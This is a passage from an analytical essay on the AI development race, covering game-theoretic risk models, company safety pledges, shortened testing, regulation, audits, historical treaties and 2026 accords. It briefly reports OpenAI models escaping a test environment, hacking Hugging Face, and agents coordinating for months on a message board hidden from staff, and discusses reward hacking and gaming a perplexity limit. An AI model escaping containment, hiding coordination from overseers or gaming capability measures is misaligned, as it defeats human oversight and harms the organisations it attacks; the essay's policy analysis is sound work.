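The companies' best argument is that a careful developer does more good at the front of the race than outside it. It can study the most capable models, and OpenAI says its best safety work has come from doing so. It can show rivals and governments that a precaution is practical. And if it came first, it would keep a more reckless company from winning.

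Suppose two companies are each working on a powerful AI system, each with a hazard rate of 0.25 a year for finishing, and whichever system is finished first has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A third company joins and works just as fast, but its system would have only a 10 percent chance of causing one. The third company finishes first a third of the time, so the overall risk falls from 50 to about 37 percent.

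However, the average wait for the system also falls, from 24 months to 16. The other two companies have less time to learn how to make their systems safe, and they may cut precautions to keep up with their new rival. If this raises their risk from 50 to more than 70 percent, the careful company has made a catastrophe more likely by joining. It must also remain careful under pressure. If its own risk rises to 50 percent, joining brings the danger forward without reducing it.

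Some evidence suggests that careful companies influence others. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic published its policy, and Google DeepMind published a framework the following May. No law required them to do so. Anthropic hoped for this kind of imitation, and still lists "example-setting" among its ways of improving safety across the industry.

But a company can also set an example by backing out of a commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" A critic in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. If even some Anthropic employees misjudged how binding the promise was, the company's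 rivals have little reason to trust its next one.

Critics also argue that each careful entrant speeds up the race. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, partly because they feared it, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. By 2022 Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA but hadn't released it widely, partly because it worried about errors and its reputation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Google's managers declared a "code red," and Google released its own chatbot within four months. Three years later, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI because Google was catching up. This is good evidence for the critics' claim, and it suggests that OpenAI made Google move faster.

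Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe is harder to judge. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe less likely, but Gan assumes that all three companies are equally careful. If the one that slows down is much more careful than its rivals, the benefit is smaller and could disappear. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how much more careful it is than its rivals, and it has an obvious interest in saying the difference is large.

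### Models and methods held back

Intentions seem to have delayed some releases. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text-generating model GPT-2 because the company feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Two students had announced their own copy by August, and OpenAI released the full model in November. The delay did the company little harm because it had no product to sell and no close rival.

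Anthropic explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. ChatGPT came out first and became the world's best-known chatbot. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use.

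No law, accident or angry customer forced Anthropic to wait, so this is probably the clearest case of intent changing what a leading AI company did. Yet Anthropic's decision delayed the public race by months at most, because OpenAI wasn't waiting. Anthropic's restraint also faded as the company grew. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and advertised that the model beat its rivals on common tests. The critic on LessWrong thought Anthropic had promised not to push AI capabilities forward, though many employees disputed that it had made such a promise.

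OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 was a more recent test. In July its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Separately, OpenAI found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be what it calls a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which now added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

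Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI did so without waiting for its rivals, which counts against the idea that no company can slow down alone. The company had already committed to pausing at the Critical threshold, so a written promise may have made a difference.

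But the pause was short and partial, and work on customer products continued. At the rate in Gan's example, a two-week delay would reduce a company's expected payoff by little more than 1 percent. After a break-in at another company, OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons to tighten its security. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same. By September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for its release.

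In December 2026, the rivals Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that neither company will publish its methods.

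Either company could have won great scientific credit by publishing first. Announcing the discovery together let them share the credit without releasing the details, much as Collins and Venter had shared a stage at the White House in 2000. Neither then had to worry about the other publishing alone.

This was still an easy case for restraint. Publishing would have angered the government and endangered the companies' own systems, which they are hurrying to move to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027. Above all, the companies withheld a finding without agreeing to slow development of the models that led to it. Since two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, a third may soon do the same. The companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs." Withholding the finding is useful mainly because it gives everyone else time to switch to newer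 cryptography.

### Signs of shorter testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to look for dangers in its new models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had about six months, and one of them said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources linked the change to competition, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient.

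OpenAI's explanation is partly convincing. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published the same month, OpenAI wrote that it was improving its models more often and had built automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence." A small update may not need six months of testing, and OpenAI said experts would still examine some models in depth. But automated tests mostly find the problems their designers thought to look for, and the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that some dangers take people a long time to find.

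The Hugging Face incident revealed a different weakness, in OpenAI's monitoring. The company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored all the training and testing in which models could use tools. Forlini reports that OpenAI's AI agents had cooperated for months before the hack by leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. Competition may have discouraged OpenAI from spending more on monitoring, or the company may simply have misjudged where the danger was.

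In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work. Longer intervals may produce better tests, but they also let a model change more between rounds. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and its account does not link them to a rival.

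The evidence on OpenAI was also mixed in the second half of 2026. The Financial Times reported that in July the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). In November the company began letting four outside organizations, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

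The evidence that competition has shortened testing is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. The 2025 report is the strongest evidence because it describes one company testing less as competition grew, but the models and testing methods also changed over that period.

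## Which rules change the incentives to race

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have safety policies that take their rivals' behavior into account, so each company's caution depends partly on what the others do. A law or agreement that covered all three could reduce that dependence. But developers compete in several ways, and a rule that changes one of them often leaves developers free to compete harder in the others.

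### Making first place worth less

Under the Bermuda Principles, the public genome laboratories gave their data away daily, so none of them could profit by owning it. They still wanted credit, which biologists earn mainly by publishing in journals, but someone else could download a laboratory's sequence and publish an analysis of it first. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe revisions between 1998 and 2003 that helped the principles survive by setting out how to use the data while being fair to the people who had produced it.

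In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lilian Coral proposes a Bermuda-style agreement for AI and a publicly funded language model that anyone could use. A public model would reduce what companies stand to gain from winning the race only if it was nearly as good as theirs, and building one that good would add another developer at the frontier.

Competitors could also share the profits. For example, the two bicycle companies competing for $8 million in Loury's patent race could agree beforehand that the loser will get part of it.

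| Winner's share of the prize | Rate per company | Expected wait (years) | Combined expected profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 5.6 |
| 75% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 6.4 |
| 55% | 0.43 | 1.16 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 1.49 | 6.7 |

If the winner keeps about 55 percent, the companies choose the pace that is best for the two of them. An even split slows them too much, because each leaves some of the work to the other.

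A smaller prize also has a large effect in Gan's model of three AI companies. If commercial leadership is worth a quarter of what the companies can expect to own, instead of half, they cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability from 50 to about 8 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

It is hard to get the likely winner to agree to share its profits. A company is most willing to promise this before anyone knows who is ahead, but it may abandon the promise later, as OpenAI did when it dropped the cap on its investors' returns. Sharing profits also doesn't reduce the incentive to race for prizes that are hard to divide, such as military power.

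### Reducing the number of rivals

Mergers and joint projects leave fewer competitors. In Gan's model, two companies use 11 percent of their computing power on capability and face a 53 percent risk of catastrophe. With three companies the risk is 75 percent, and with four or five it is 81 percent. But in Polborn's model, where the least careful competitor determines the risk for everyone, the risk is highest with two competitors. A merger that takes an industry from three companies to two could therefore lower or raise the risk.

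Competition law may block such a merger, or even an agreement to slow down. Gan notes that US law weighs the benefits of some research joint ventures and standards against their harms. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output.

The history of car pollution shows why regulators might hesitate to let competitors cooperate on precautions. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 not to compete on pollution controls. They had agreed to share patents on the equipment and, according to the government, to delay installing it. The companies settled without a trial, so no court decided whether the government was right. But when an agreement removes the reward for being first, it can also remove the incentive to invent better precautions.

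### Tests, licenses and liability

If the law makes every developer run the same safety tests, nobody can get ahead by skipping them, but developers can still speed up in other ways. In Gan's model, when all three companies have to raise the share of computing power they use for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, they also raise the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves less for their customers. If safety research instead becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk falls from 75 to 66 percent. It would fall to 63 percent if the companies didn't speed up in response.

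A test also has to happen before a model can do harm. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system in which companies give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before public release, according to CGTN (2026). Such testing could catch a model that helps criminals, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face in July, because that happened during internal testing. A rule to prevent such accidents would have to cover training and testing as well as release.

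The White House finished its framework for evaluating models in August but wouldn't reveal its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), "We can't have secret, voluntary rules." Yet the government had already shown that it could stop a release. In June it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by putting them under export controls until the company strengthened their security.

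That episode is good evidence that a government can hold back a leading company. But a decision about one company's models lets its competitors keep developing theirs. A published standard would apply to every company, and each could plan for it. The White House's proposal for national AI legislation would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

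To change the incentive to race, penalties need to be large compared with the prize. At the rate in Gan's example, finishing a month sooner raises a company's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, or about $27 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Companies may obey for other reasons, such as protecting their reputation, but neither fine would remove the financial reason to hurry.

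Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so regulators don't have to know in advance which precautions a developer should take. It works badly when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $10 billion.

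American nuclear liability law offers a partial solution. If an accident costs more than one plant's insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' precautions. But the law also caps the industry's liability, so the public still bears the remaining cost of the worst accidents.

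### Audits and inspections

A developer willing to hold back if its rivals do the same needs to know what they are doing. Outside auditors can help, but a race gives companies a reason to hide what the auditors need to report. In autumn 2026 the evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

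Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of faster research methods could intensify the race. But a rival that can't see the evidence has to trust METR's judgment. Companies could address this by publishing a few standard figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These would be more useful if every company calculated them the same way and outsiders checked them.

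Rival states have let each other inspect closely guarded weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Inspection had made violations easier to detect, but it couldn't force a country to stop them.

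Missiles are easier to count than improvements in software. Inspectors could watch large data centers, which are hard to hide, but a country might make progress by using the same chips more efficiently. An agreement on AI would probably need to let inspectors see what the chips were doing, without letting them copy the models.

### Agreeing on a speed

Limiting speed is the most direct way to change the race, and even a moderate limit helps. In Gan's model, the best common rule stretches an 18-month race to 69 months, which no government seems likely to accept. But a rule that adds at most 12 months still lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Who takes part matters as much as the limit. Capping capability research at 10 percent of computing power lowers the risk to 52 percent if all three companies do it, but only to 68 percent if one does.

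A 1922 naval agreement offers an encouraging precedent. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and, with a few exceptions, to stop building new ones for ten years. This halted an expensive race between countries that didn't fully trust one another. It helped that battleships take years to build and are almost impossible to hide.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers but not their number. Navies soon competed to build the largest cruisers it allowed, until another treaty restricted those in 1930. In 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty. The limits worked only on the ships they covered, and only while all the main powers thought them better than a race.

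### Keeping the leader ahead

Export controls slow a rival rather than the leader, and they can make a race safer if the leader uses its larger lead to be more careful. In the public-information version of the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4 when enmity is 0.5. If export controls double the lead, the safety level rises to 0.8. If they also double enmity, it stays at 0.4.

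American controls on advanced chips seem to have hurt Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not a lack of money. Yet DeepSeek released a powerful model in January 2025, partly because it had learned to use its computing power efficiently. The controls also gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which it had already been trying to do for years.

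The United States stopped sharing atomic secrets with Britain in 1946, which strengthened the case for a British bomb. Britain tested one in 1952, though it might well have built one anyway.

Even a large lead over China may not make American companies more careful, because their closest rivals are other American companies. If OpenAI is only a month behind Anthropic, Anthropic can't safely slow down just because a Chinese developer is a year behind. Export controls give companies more time to be careful, but they lead to more caution only if a domestic rule makes the leading companies use that time for it.

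### Building the defense first

Governments can speed up the defense against a dangerous technology instead of slowing the technology itself. In the earlier example, where the defense takes ten years to develop, halving the dangerous device's hazard rate cuts the chance that the device arrives first from 63 to 39 percent. Developing the defense in five years would reduce it by the same amount, and it requires no agreement with a rival.

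In cryptography, for example, the US government began a public competition in 2016 for codes that future quantum computers couldn't break, and published the first standards in 2024. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, the newer codes were ready and unaffected. This was partly luck, because the government had been preparing for a different threat.

The defense still has to reach the people who need it, and many computer systems were using the older codes when the companies announced their discovery. Some research also helps attackers as well as defenders. An AI model that finds security flaws so that companies can fix them will find the same flaws for a criminal. Stafford and colleagues showed that making a technology somewhat safer can encourage rivals to use it before it is safe enough.

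### The agreements of autumn 2026

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of safety controls. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behavior during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and set up an independent committee of the board to receive the reports.

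These controls affect precautions and, to a lesser extent, observation. They might have helped OpenAI. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed staff safety warnings months before OpenAI's models broke into other organizations' computers (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Leaders would find it harder to ignore a board committee that received such warnings directly. But companies don't have to publish their audits, so the accord gives them little reason to trust one another.

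The accord also has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said it was only "a start." In Gan's model, audits of this kind can lower the risk by improving safety work, but they don't reduce what each company gains by going faster.

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could help one developer avoid repeating another's accident. But the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The two leading countries, the United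 States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the largest developers.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on November 23 for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such a framework could reach rivals that a national law cannot. Sam Altman had also asked for global standards when he addressed the UN Security Council in September (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). For now, Guterres's call only sets a deadline for negotiations and does not change what developers may do.

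| | Part of the race it acts on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 29 | Precautions, with some observation | Speed, penalties and publication of audits |
| Paris Call, November 9 | Observation, with some precautions | Speed, deadlines and the countries and companies that didn't sign |
| UN call, November 23 | Observation, through independent oversight | The rules themselves |
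| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November 30 | Speed, through limits on capability | The first limit, who checks and what happens to violators |
| Kaplan's reply, December 4 | How to measure a limit on speed | Where to set it and how to enforce it |

### A limit on capability

OpenAI's proposal came closest to a speed limit. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and go beyond each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind, and said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost."

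Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the companies did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits." That description is accurate for now, but it will be too harsh if the companies fill in the details.

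OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements a week earlier. Under his proposal, companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Perplexity is useful because a company can measure it without knowing which new abilities to test for.

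Comparing companies is difficult because their models divide text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total error of 12 units. If one divides the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their average errors per token are 1.2 and 0.8, so the second appears much better. Measuring the error per character would solve this problem, as long as the companies tested their models on the same text.

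Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but raised three objections. The first is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, his example was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than the company's o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

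Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by training a model to predict text slightly worse without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would seem weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and harder to cheat than a requirement to write a convincing safety argument.

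The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, just as the naval treaty pushed countries toward cruisers. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a model may learn to earn the reward in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan wants companies to also track a model's overall abilities after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

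Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but they don't justify doing without a limit, and his extra measures would close some of the gaps. However, a limit can also make the race riskier once it loosens. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies can spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Trailing companies can also use that time to catch up with the leader. When the limit loosens, several evenly matched companies may be ready to move at once, which is when the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the least caution.

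### The case against slowing down

Delaying a technology can also harm people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI because it is already helping to find treatments for diseases. Drug regulation offers some evidence of the harm caution can do. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new American drugs fell by more than half after a 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The decline may have had other causes, but some patients probably died waiting for drugs that the law delayed.

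How much delay is worthwhile depends on the danger. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Even if an AI system could prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. For a bicycle battery that might burn down a few houses, the same calculation would justify only a short delay. People can also still benefit from AI during a slower race. In Gan's model, companies under a common rule use most of their computing power to serve customers with existing models.

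Rules can also protect companies that are already ahead. A $50 million safety review is a minor expense for Google but could ruin a start-up. After the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers and were more likely to keep the biggest ones, as Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). Most of that effect was gone by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

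Altman has warned that a few companies or people could end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). His own company might be one of them, so the warning deserves to be taken seriously whether he is proposing rules or opposing them. An expensive license favors the leading companies, but a limit on capability holds back only the companies that have reached it.

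Rivals outside an agreement are a harder problem. Suppose five companies each have a hazard rate of 0.1 a year for finishing a powerful AI system, and the first system finished determines the outcome. Four of the companies are careful, and each of their systems would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The fifth is reckless, and its system would have a 50 percent chance. Since each company is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk of catastrophe is 18 percent.

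If the four careful companies agree to go half as fast, the average wait rises from two years to more than three. But the reckless company, which hasn't signed the agreement, becomes more likely to finish first. Its chance rises from 20 to 33 percent, and the overall risk rises from 18 to 23 percent. To bring the overall risk back below 18 percent, the careful companies would have to use the extra time to cut their own risk from 10 to less than 2 percent. They could also do it by sharing their safety methods with the reckless company, if that lowered its risk from 50 to below 34 percent.
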